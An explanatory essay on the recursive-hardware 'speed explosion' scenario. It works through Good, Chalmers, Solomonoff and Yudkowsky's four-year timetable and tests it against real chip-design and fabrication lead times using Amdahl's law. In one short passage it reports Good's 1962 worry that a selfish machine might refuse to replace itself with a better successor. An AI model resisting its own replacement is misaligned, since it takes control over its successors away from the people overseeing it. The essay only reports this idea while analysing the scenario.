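# AI-designed computer generations and the future of human engineering

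## What is the scenario, and what does it say about human engineers?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability caused by machines improving their successors. Writers on computing have discussed the idea since at least the 1950s. In one version, the improvement comes from faster hardware. Engineers build a machine as capable as themselves, and it designs a faster computer. It then runs on that computer and designs the next one sooner. After enough rounds, the machines far exceed human intelligence and do the engineering without human help. Each round, from specifying a new computer chip to using it in large numbers, is a hardware generation.

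The story combines the claim that machines would improve quickly and keep improving with the claim that human engineers would no longer be needed. The second claim does not simply follow from the first, and "needed" is ambiguous.

### Good's argument

Discussions of the scenario usually start with a short passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Most of the paper is about how a brain-like machine might work, but people remember the passage on consequences. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent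 machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control.

Good left a step implicit, which the philosopher David Chalmers later supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). People built the first such machine, so if it can design something better than people can, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds.

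The scenario depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This might be false. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain that yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even an endless line of successors would then never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point, so there would be no intelligence explosion. More intelligent systems might also not be much better at design, because design ability depends on something else.

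Critics took up both doubts. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Chalmers's paper, reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander expected diminishing returns in design ability. Another AI researcher, Drew McDermott, doubted that hardware improves along any smooth path, since breakthroughs in hardware design come unpredictably and in jumps. Chalmers replied to McDermott in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*, that the argument never required a method that people could extend forever. He argued that a small extension past the human level would be enough, because the process would then continue by the proportionality thesis. This is a fair defense of the general argument, but a weaker defense of the hardware version, which needs repeated chip improvements on something like a schedule.

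The argument is also about what machines could do, and leaves open whether they would do it. Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones, such as a war, a ban, a shortage of resources, or unwillingness. Good had already considered unwillingness in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The argument contains no dates, so the missed predictions don't refute it, but they are a reason to be cautious about predicting when such machines will arrive.

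The scenario appeared first in fiction. In *The Last Evolution*, a short story by John W. Campbell (1932), aliens attack an Earth whose people have lived for generations on the work of intelligent machines. The machines pool their knowledge to build a new thinking machine, F-1. F-1 builds a better one, F-2, which makes F-1 obsolete, and F-2 eventually builds a being of pure force that sends the aliens home. Of the fiction his commentators had discussed, Chalmers thought this story perhaps came closest to a true chain of machines designing smarter machines. It doesn't quite fit the "last invention", though. Although the machines do all the building, the idea that leads to F-2 comes from a human scientist, through intuitive leaps that F-1 can follow and check but did not make.

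### Smarter, faster, or more numerous

Good's definition starts with a machine far more intelligent than any human. The hardware version starts with a machine that only equals a skilled engineer, which isn't enough by itself to start Good's chain of improvements, because a machine exactly as good as its designers has no obvious advantage over them. Chalmers adds a separate premise that people will probably be able to slightly extend whatever method produces a human-level machine, such as a learning algorithm. The hardware version can instead run the machine faster without changing its intelligence.

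Chalmers calls this route the speed explosion. Human engineers have designed computers that double in speed at regular intervals. If human-level machines did the design work while running on the processors they were improving, each improvement would speed up the designers, who would then finish the next one sooner. In the best-known version, which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

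An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, and Chalmers says that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. A computer simulation of a particular human brain, run a thousand times faster, would do years of work in a day, but it would still be that person's mind, with that person's blind spots. Making the simulation more accurate wouldn't make it cleverer either. Conversely, each machine in a series could be wiser than the last but no faster, so that every new generation took as long as the one before it.

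In a footnote, Chalmers mentions a further possibility, a population explosion in which the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly. The idea comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who reasoned in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first human-level machine would be very expensive, but training the next would cost very little because one machine's memory can be copied to another. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind advances in computer science. Ten thousand copies of one human-level machine would therefore come close to matching the whole field.

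Solomonoff's model of what happens next has two equations. In the first, the research community, human and artificial together, grows at a rate equal to the money spent on machines multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys (dc/dt = Rx). In the second, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar rises in proportion to the size of that community (d ln x/dt = Ac). A larger community therefore makes computing cheaper, which lets the same spending add researchers faster. With any constant spending, the size of the community becomes infinite at a finite date. He noted that such infinities usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid.

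Chalmers also credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but Solomonoff's equations have no term for how fast a single machine thinks. Progress accelerates in them because more researchers are at work. Solomonoff was unsure how well a count of researchers modeled the process. In an afterthought to the essay, he suggested that one machine with many times the capacity of a human would achieve far more than the same capacity split among separate researchers, since its parts could share everything instead of being limited to speech. If he was right, adding more copies can become something like adding intelligence once the copies are connected closely enough.

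A new hardware generation lets the owner of a machine run one copy of a program faster, or run more copies side by side for the same money. Speed and extra copies are not perfectly interchangeable, because some calculations have to wait for the results of others. A program gives the same answers sooner on a faster chip, but it does not become more intelligent. A machine that gets through ten years of engineering in a week may produce only what a good engineer could have produced in ten years. People or machines can use the extra computing power to train a more intelligent program, but that is a separate piece of work and may not succeed.

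### How a chip comes to exist

Designing a faster computer takes a long series of different jobs, and Good's premise about intellectual activity fits some of them much better than others.

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that holds a very large number of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, beneath layers of wiring. Engineers begin a new chip by writing a specification of what it must do, how fast, and within what limits of power and cost. At this stage, somebody has to guess which programs customers will want to run when the chip is ready. Logic designers then describe exactly how the circuits should behave, in a language that resembles computer code, and software translates the description into a network of simple circuits. The next step is verification, which means checking before manufacture that the design meets its specification. Engineers simulate the chip on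 enormous numbers of test cases and prove some of its properties mathematically, because nobody can rewire a finished chip. In practice, verification happens alongside logic design, and designers repeatedly have to fix parts of their work as engineers find errors.

Layout assigns every circuit in the network a position on the silicon and every connection a path. Engineers check that signals arrive on time, that the chip won't overheat, and that the factory can make each shape. "Chip design" usually means the work up to this point.

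At tape-out, the designers hand the finished layout to the factory. The factory uses the layout to make a set of masks, which work rather like stencils, and builds the chips in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, it coats the disc, exposes it to light through a mask, etches away material and adds new material. Next, during testing and packaging, machines cut the disc into separate chips and mount the good ones on a base that connects them to power, memory and other chips. In the last stage, installation, technicians put the packaged chips into servers and the servers into a building with enough electricity and cooling, and programmers adapt their software to the new hardware. If the first chips have a serious fault, the team corrects the layout and the factory has to make them again.

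Up to tape-out, the work consists of turning one description into another. Good had this sort of activity in mind, and a machine that thinks faster could plausibly do it faster. After tape-out, people and equipment still have to move, heat, coat and etch physical material, though better thinking can improve the plan for that work.

Manufacturing also requires its own research. Improving process technology, the manufacturing methods and tools that determine how small and efficient a chip's parts can be, takes experiments with real materials as well as thought. In the same year as Good's article, the engineer Gordon Moore published the observation that the number of transistors manufacturers can economically fit on a chip doubles at fairly regular intervals. This trend, known as Moore's law, is the result of many engineers' work in chip design and process technology, and no law of physics guarantees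 that it will continue. The speed explosion relies on a closely related trend in computing speed and supposes that machines could take over all of the work behind it.

### What "unnecessary" could mean

Suppose the machines do take over. There are still three different things that someone might mean by saying that human engineering has become unnecessary.

In one sense, human engineering is unnecessary if the process can run without people. This sense is closest to Good's "last invention", although his argument strictly covers inventing and not manufacturing. Human engineering remains necessary in this sense if machines write every specification and draw every layout but human technicians still repair the etching equipment. An editor of the book that carried Good's 1962 essay suggested in a note that human scientists might keep an advantage even at inventing in certain very hard fields, because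 they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

Or it might mean that nobody would pay for an engineer's work. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, went straight from machines taking over the problems of science and technology to people no longer having to work. But a machine that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now, and a law might require a human engineer to sign the plans even if a machine drew them. Solomonoff at least gave a reason for expecting engineers to lose their wages. He expected the hardware for a human-level machine to keep getting cheaper until artificial intelligence cost less than human intelligence.

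The remaining meaning is that people no longer decide what the machines build. That authority is separate from skill and pay. A factory owner may be unable to do any job in the factory and still choose what it makes.

In Good's 1962 essay, machines can do the engineering without people, but people keep the authority. He imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would advance explosively, human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and efficient robots designed by the machines would put people out of work. But the robots would take their orders from people, and Good wanted there eventually to be only one of the great machines, controlled by the United Nations. He also expected the machines to give political and economic advice, and joked that people would accept it if it was sensible and came out of a sufficiently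 impressive box.

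## Where does the four-year timetable come from?

The four years are the sum of a series of design times, each half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed had been doubling about every two years under human engineers. He then supposed that every doubling takes two years of subjective time, whoever does the designing. Subjective time is measured by the work done rather than by the calendar, so a machine with an engineer's abilities that runs at twice human speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

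| Doubling | Designers' speed during the work | Calendar time for this doubling | Total calendar time | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | human speed | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 times human | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3rd | 4 times | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 4th | 8 times | 3 months | 3.75 years | 8 years |
| 10th | 512 times | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 20 years |
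| 20th | 524,288 times | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 40 years |

The first doubling takes two years, half of the four, and each later doubling takes half of the time that is left. The total approaches four years but never exceeds it, because an infinite series in which each term is half the one before adds up to twice its first term.

Yudkowsky summarized the argument in four lines in a 1996 message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for transforming human beings through technology. He wrote that computing power would go to infinity four years after computers doing research reached human equivalence. Twelve days later, in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he used a doubling time of eighteen months instead, which reduced the total to three years.

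He also estimated a date, starting from 10^17 operations per second for the human brain and 10^12 for the computers of the time. Closing that gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each, and adding three more years gives roughly 2025. That year has passed, which counts against his estimate of when machines would match human researchers, but not against the three or four years, which begin only when machines reach that level.

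The series gives exactly four years because it assumes that the designers work at a constant speed until each new computer is finished and then jump to double speed. If they could instead move to slightly faster hardware every day, the same assumptions would otherwise give 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

Another member of the list replied in the thread *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that if everyone thinks ten times faster, progress may be ten times faster by the clock but is no faster in subjective time. The machine designers in the series would work through forty subjective years of engineering to get twenty doublings, and they would never experience the infinite speed at the end. They are also no better at engineering after the twentieth doubling than before the first.

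Chalmers changed this last feature. In his variant, each machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and both quantities would pass every finite level within four years. The short timetable comes almost entirely from the growing speed. The extra intelligence doesn't shorten it, because Chalmers keeps the design time at two subjective years. If each 10 percent gain also reduced the work needed for the next design proportionately, the total would fall only to about three years and eight months. Without the growing speed, a gain of 10 percent every two years would take more than fourteen years to double intelligence.

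### Why two subjective years?

Yudkowsky's four lines answered the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that enhanced intelligence wasn't necessary, because a repeating Moore's law, with the machines doing the work, would outpace any task, no matter how its difficulty grew.

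This doesn't meet Hanson's objection, because it assumes that every doubling takes two subjective years. Doublings would then never get harder, which is what Hanson doubted. Hanson (1996) replied the next day, under the same heading, that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the subjective years.

William Kitchen (1996), another member of the list, thought Hanson's point about smartness didn't weaken the argument, since the machines start with human-level intelligence and need only speed after that. He took Hanson's other point further, arguing that the historical doubling time could be read as two subjective years only if engineers' capacity had stayed the same while computers improved, and it hadn't. Chip designers already used computers to simulate circuits, route wires and check designs for errors, so each generation of chips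 had helped with the next. There were also far more designers than before. Kitchen expected progress with intelligent machines to follow much the same curve, perhaps with a shorter doubling time but still a constant one.

The timetable depends heavily on how much more design work each doubling takes than the last. Suppose that better tools and extra staff let the industry do 20 percent more design work with each doubling, but each doubling still took two calendar years. Each doubling must then have taken 20 percent more work than the last. Machines that doubled in speed each time would cut each interval to 60 percent of the one before, instead of half, and the series would add up to five years. If each doubling took 50 percent more work than the last, the total would be eight years. If each took twice as much work, every doubling would take two calendar years and there would be no limit date,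 which is close to what Kitchen predicted.

Yudkowsky later doubted that tools had made such a large difference. In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving the engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He didn't expect the old machines to slow progress to its 1998 level, or the new ones to make it ten times faster. If he was right, faster tools explain only part of the record, and Kitchen's argument has to rely more on the growing number of designers.

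### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff had arrived at a finite date eleven years before Yudkowsky, by counting researchers instead of speeding them up. His model has five symbols:

- t is the time in years from a chosen starting date.
- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. The community at the start counts as 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also counts as 1 at the start.
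- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At starting prices, R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year.
- A is a constant that links the size of the community to the speed at which computing gets cheaper.

His two equations are dc/dt = Rx for the growth of the community and d(ln x)/dt = Ac for the growth of computing power per dollar.

Solomonoff set A from the four years that human researchers had been taking to double computing power per dollar. With c fixed at 1, the logarithm of x has to rise by ln 2 in four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would double x in two years.

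The two equations combine into one. The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. If we differentiate the first equation, we find that the growth of the community accelerates at the rate R(dx/dt), which equals Ac(Rx). Since Rx is just dc/dt, the acceleration is Ac(dc/dt), and this is the rate of change of Ac²/2. So dc/dt must equal Ac²/2 plus a constant. At the start, c and x are both 1 and dc/dt is R, which makes the constant R − A/2. The result is Solomonoff's third equation:

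dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The infinity comes from the squared term. In ordinary exponential growth, dc/dt is proportional to c, and every doubling takes the same time. Here, once c is large, dc/dt is nearly proportional to c². A community of twice the size adds researchers four times as fast, so its next doubling takes half as long. Going from c to 2c takes about 1/(Ac) years, or seven months from 10 to 20 and three and a half months from 20 to 40. These intervals halve as Yudkowsky's do, and from c = 10 they add up to about fourteen months.

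Solomonoff put the date of infinity at 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1, and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Integrating his equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. He may have calculated in coarse steps, which would explain the gap of about a tenth of a year, but the gap doesn't affect his argument.

The small effect of spending is more surprising. Cutting it by a factor of a hundred, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, delays the infinity by only about seventeen years, because even a small budget eventually buys a large community of artificial researchers if the price of computing keeps halving. At the lowest rate of spending, the artificial researchers take roughly fifteen of the twenty-one years to equal the human ones. For most of that time, people do most of the research and the price of computing falls at about its usual rate.

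Solomonoff used hardware prices to turn these intervals into dates. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, bringing the cost of the ten thousand machines down to $100 million in 2025. He started the model at that point. At those prices, $10 million a year would buy a tenth of a community each year, so R is 0.1 and the infinity comes about eleven years later, around 2036.

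The model also begins with a human-level machine that somebody has already built and trained. Solomonoff thought building one would first require a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. That estimate leaves far more room for error than the eleven years do.

He needed a community only a hundred times larger than the human one, not an infinite one, and he thought growth of at least this much was very likely within the eleven years. With R = 0.1, the exact solution passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. At that size, computing power per dollar doubles every fifteen days. Someone would have to design, manufacture and install better hardware every fifteen days to keep up, and the equations leave out all of this work except the research.

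In his warning about infinities, Solomonoff identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the weak point. The fall had lasted only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to continue the trend for several more factors of ten. Beyond that, he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past".

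His two afterthoughts would shift the timetable in opposite directions. The hardware for one human-level machine might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had guessed. If the cost halves every four years, that would delay the starting point by six to thirteen years. But he also thought he had overestimated how large a machine would be needed to match the whole community, by at least the same factor and probably much more, because the parts of one large machine can share their work so well. He gave no revised date.

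### What an infinite answer can mean

Nobody in this debate needs to believe that computing power will literally become infinite. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) finds that such infinities are common in the growth models it reviews. In one simple equation, knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, but X becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is greater than 1. Solomonoff's equation behaves like the case φ = 2 once the community is large.

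Some economists reject any model with φ above 1 because it predicts infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg disagrees because a model can describe growth well for a long time and then fail near the infinity because of something it leaves out. The predicted date may still mark an abrupt change in how the system behaves.

One of his examples is human population growth. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, which is Solomonoff's second equation with people in place of researchers. Better technology then feeds more people, and in the model the population becomes infinite at a finite date. Real population growth stopped following this kind of curve in the 1970s. Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg also discusses, attributes the change to people having fewer children and investing more in each.

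The example supports Sandberg's defense of such models, but it also shows how they can go wrong. Growth stopped accelerating because people changed their behavior, long before the population neared a physical limit. Chip development could leave the predicted curve in the same way, perhaps after only one or two doublings. Sandberg recommends using the models to see how different assumptions change the outcome, and putting less weight on the dates.

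### Yudkowsky's retreat from the series

By 1998, Yudkowsky had published a longer version of the halving series in his online essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that the time needed to double hardware performance depended on the total amount of thinking done, but he couldn't tell whether this included all human thinking or only hardware research.

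Hanson thought that both readings fit history poorly. In the version he reprinted in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware doubling times. He also didn't think doubling times had shortened as fast as the number of hardware researchers had grown, although he asked whether anyone had figures. If the number of researchers doubled next year, he wouldn't expect the doubling time to halve. This is also an objection to Solomonoff, whose second equation gives a halved doubling time in that case.

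Damien Sullivan, another participant, made a similar point to Kitchen's. He said engineers already used each chip to design a faster one, and he saw no reason why removing people from that loop would make growth explosive instead of exponential.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had written the passage only to show newcomers how feedback can make growth explode, not as a technical case. He conceded that a repeating Moore's law was not a believable prediction. He saw no justification for extending the eighteen-month doubling time forever, or for assuming that artificial intelligences would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as people. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. He regarded it as a "least-case argument", meaning that the real process would probably go faster.

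Yudkowsky had already called the arguments "totally implausible" in his 1996 letter with the eighteen-month figure, saying they were too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another. Two days later, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he planned an introduction to the subject for newcomers (Yudkowsky, 1996). He put the doubling argument first because it was the easiest to understand, and labeled it an "attention-catcher".

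Hanson wasn't satisfied with the reply. He said the series was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages, and that the criticisms suggested it might be much too optimistic in other respects. He was right about the logic. A scenario that omits some things that would speed up the process and others that would slow it down can't be used as a minimum rate of progress until someone shows that the omitted delays are smaller than the omitted gains.

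Yudkowsky still expected rapid change after giving up the series. In the same message, he guessed that with enough computing power and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a machine with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. This forecast was much more aggressive than the four-year timetable, and he supported it mainly with his own confidence and what nanotechnology experts had told him.

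Yudkowsky says on his website that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. Chalmers notes that the 1996 essay is also labeled obsolete, and that Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither its date nor its argument from hardware trends. Chalmers doesn't adopt the four-year timetable either. His own argument requires only that machines far beyond human intelligence follow within decades of the first machine more intelligent than any human, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

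### What the timetable needs

The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who doubts the four-year timetable has to doubt at least one of the five assumptions behind it. Some of these are more likely to be wrong than others.

The machines have to match human designers in number as well as ability. An entire industry took roughly two years to double computing speed, with thousands of people working on different parts of the problem. A single machine as good as one engineer would not repeat this in two years. The timetable therefore starts only when there are enough machines to replace everyone who contributed to the earlier doublings, including the people who developed the manufacturing methods.

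The four-year timetable also requires that design labor be the only thing that takes time. A fixed delay, such as time in the factory, doesn't shrink as the designers think faster, so it adds the same amount to every generation even as design time approaches zero. With a delay of one year per generation, ten doublings would take about fourteen years instead of four, and the total would grow without limit as the doublings continued.

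The four-year timetable assumes that each doubling takes the same effort. A modest rise in effort would only lengthen it, as the five-year and eight-year totals above show. But if the work doubles each time, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and the doublings stop coming faster. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how fast research effort has risen in practice.

The four-year timetable assumes that doubling chip speed doubles the rate of useful design work, even though the designers may have to wait for test results, for data from elsewhere in the machine, or for one another. If each doubling made design only one and a half times as fast, each interval would be two-thirds as long as the last and the total would be six years.

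Finally, the timetable assumes that no physical limit or human decision interrupts the process. Chalmers accepts that the known laws of physics rule out an endless series, but a distant limit hardly affects the timetable. If progress stopped at a thousand times the starting speed, the machines would still take almost four years to get there. Human decisions could interrupt the process much earlier. Somebody has to pay for each generation and agree to use it. After the tenth doubling, the next design would be ready in seventeen hours, so an owner who took a week to check a new computer before giving it the design work would put the process behind schedule.

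## How long does a hardware generation take?

A new advanced chip takes roughly three to five years to go from the start of design to mass production. The four-year timetable counts all of that time as design work, but faster designers would shorten only part of it.

The estimate is based on remarks by C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that customers need two to three years of preparation to make full use of an advanced process, and another one to two years to bring an approved product to full production. Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* that customers spend the first period learning to design a complex chip on the new process and working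 closely with the manufacturer. Wei did not make clear whether the first period includes the whole design, so the total may be longer than three to five years.

### From specification to tape-out

Anna Goldie, co-founder of Ricursive Intelligence, which is developing AI to design chips, also says chip design takes two to three years. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, quotes her as saying the company's approach will cut this to weeks. She has a commercial reason to overstate how long design takes now, but her figure is close to Wei's. Her figure is for chip design as a whole, with no separate times for architecture (choosing the chip's main parts and how they work together), logic design and layout.

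Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, ran the survey with Wilson Research Group. Most of the 604 participants' projects were behind schedule. Half of a two- to three-year project would be twelve to eighteen months, but eliminating verification would shorten the schedule by less than that because it overlaps with logic design.

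Faster computers could speed up most of the work before tape-out, but verification is a partial exception. Engineers simulate each new chip on existing computers, and a chip with twice as many circuits gives them at least twice as much to simulate, so computers that are twice as fast may only keep up.

### From tape-out to working chips

Once the factory has its masks, it processes wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many chips. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical time for the 2-nanometer process, the newest in volume production. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, says it can do the same work in 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. When it made these claims, it had only completed the design of its first 2-nanometer test chip. It plans to start mass production in 2027.

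Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. ECIA says the whole manufacturing cycle for chips in general takes from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months. For leading-edge chips, 120 days of processing plus assembly and testing comes to five or six months. These totals exclude mask-making, because ECIA counts factory time only from the start of wafer processing.

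AI chips may take longer than this because a finished processor can still have to wait for packaging. The manufacturer usually mounts the processor beside stacks of memory chips on a shared base, which requires finished memory and specialized equipment. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

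The first version of a chip usually has faults that need fixing. Engineers call it "first-silicon success" when that version can go into production without a redesign. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, wrote in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that only 5 percent of participants working on custom chips reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024.

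Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier rates of 32 percent in 2020 and 24 percent in 2022. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable. The newest figure also comes from a small group, since 5 percent of the 320 participants working on custom chips is about sixteen people, if everyone answered the question. Siemens EDA also sells tools meant to prevent such failures. Still, the 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same recruitment method, and even at the best earlier rate, about two-thirds of participants did not have a working first version.

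Foster doesn't attribute the fall to any single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that pass every check separately but fail when hardware, software and real workloads are combined. The software may even run correctly on a simulated version of the chip. Engineers discover these faults only when they have a physical chip to test.

If a correction affects every layer of a leading-edge chip, the chip needs another 120 days of processing, followed by assembly and testing. This adds about five months, not counting the time engineers spend finding the fault. If the correction affects only the wiring, the factory may be able to start from partly finished wafers it has kept.

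### Volume production and installation

Even after a chip works, computers that use it take time to become widespread. TSMC began high-volume production on its 2-nanometer process in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the process brought in 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30 percent for the older 3-nanometer process.

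The machines in the scenario wouldn't have to wait for full production. They could run on the first batches of chips and leave later ones to other customers. This would remove some of the one to two years that Wei allows for increasing production, but only if the first batches could run enough machines to replace a whole industry's designers.

Installation also takes planning. On TSMC's January call, Wei said the large cloud companies had told him they started working on power for their data centers five or six years earlier. They can put new chips into buildings they have already prepared, so this doesn't add five years to every generation. It would cause a delay if the machines suddenly needed much more computing power than anyone had planned for. TSMC already checks the progress of data centers so that its chips don't sit in storage.

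### New processes and new factories

The durations so far assume that a suitable manufacturing process and a factory already exist. Creating them takes much longer. Wei told investors on TSMC's July 2026 call that there are "no shortcuts" and that developing a process such as A14, the company's next major step after 2 nanometers, then building the capacity and increasing production, now takes five to seven years.

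Building a factory accounts for part of this time. Wei said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Most of TSMC's 2026 spending on capacity will therefore produce chips in 2028 and 2029.

Some of this time depends on permits and work schedules, which have little to do with physics. The engineering company Exyte estimates that a chip factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to 3DTested's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permits and planning take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 in the United States, where builders also don't work around the clock.

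A new hardware generation can use an existing manufacturing process. TSMC has made 3-nanometer chips in volume since late 2022 and is still building factories for that process, including one due to start production in 2028. AI systems could design several generations of chips for the same process, but all the improvement would then have to come from better designs or from using more silicon.

A new manufacturing process makes chips only modestly faster. TSMC expects A14 chips to run 10 to 15 percent faster than 2-nanometer chips at the same power, or to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. It also expects to fit close to 20 percent more circuitry into the same area. At 10 to 15 percent per step, doubling the speed would take about five to seven new processes. Designers who want to double a computer's performance in one generation have to get most of the gain from something other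 than the new process.

### Why yearly releases are misleading

Lead time is how long one hardware generation takes from start to finish, and cadence is the interval between releases. Cadence can be shorter than lead time when projects overlap. If each chip takes three years to design and manufacture, a company that starts a new project every year with a different team can release a faster chip every year.

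TSMC's processes overlap in the same way. It began volume production at 2 nanometers in late 2025, plans to do so with A14 in 2028, and expects two variants of A14 to follow in 2029. If A14 takes five to seven years, work on it began between 2021 and 2023, years before volume production started at 2 nanometers.

The speed explosion depends heavily on lead time, because a new computer can speed up only the design work that remains. Suppose the company with three-year projects releases a chip in January. A team halfway through its project can use the new computers for the second half, but a team that sent its layout to the factory in December gets no help with that design. Only a team that starts in January can use the new computers for all of its work, and its chip will be the third release after the one it is using.

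The two years in Yudkowsky's series are the interval between hardware generations, which was shorter than the time each took to develop because the industry was working on several at once. Yudkowsky treats the two years as the time needed to create one computer from scratch with the help of the last. If a generation takes four years to develop, a strict chain of machines designing their successors starts with a four-year step.

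### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. He was discussing computers with several processors, but the same reasoning applies to a hardware generation.

Suppose a generation needs D years of design at human speed and F years of fixed delay. If the designers work s times as fast, the generation takes D/s + F years. The pace of the whole generation then rises by this factor:

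S = (D + F) / (D/s + F)

Let p be the share of the original time that goes into design, so p = D/(D + F). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by D + F gives the usual form of Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the designers get faster, p/s shrinks toward zero, and S approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a generation takes 18 months of design and six months of fixed delay. Design is three-quarters of the total, so p is 0.75 and the pace can rise at most fourfold. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes nine months of design and six months of delay. By the tenth doubling, they finish the design in about 26 hours and wait six months for the computer.

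Ten doublings would increase speed about a thousandfold. They would take the machines about eight years, three for design and five for fixed delay, compared with twenty years at a constant human pace. Every further doubling would add at least six months, so the series would never reach infinite speed.

The result depends a lot on the delay. The next table keeps the 1.5 years of design and changes only the fixed delay.

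| Fixed delay per generation | What it might represent | Ten doublings | Ten doublings at human pace | Greatest possible rise in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Design alone | 3 years | 15 years | No limit |
| 43 days | Rapidus's claim for urgent orders, plus four weeks of assembly and testing | 4.2 years | 16.2 years | About 14 times |
| 78 days | Rapidus's ordinary claim, plus the same four weeks | 5.1 years | 17.1 years | 8 times |
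| 6 months | About one pass through a leading-edge factory today | 8 years | 20 years | 4 times |
| 1 year | About two passes, because the first chips had faults | 13 years | 25 years | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | Two passes and a year of increasing production | 23 years | 35 years | 1.75 times |

The half-year in the example is therefore optimistic by current standards, since it allows for no serious mistakes and no time to increase production.

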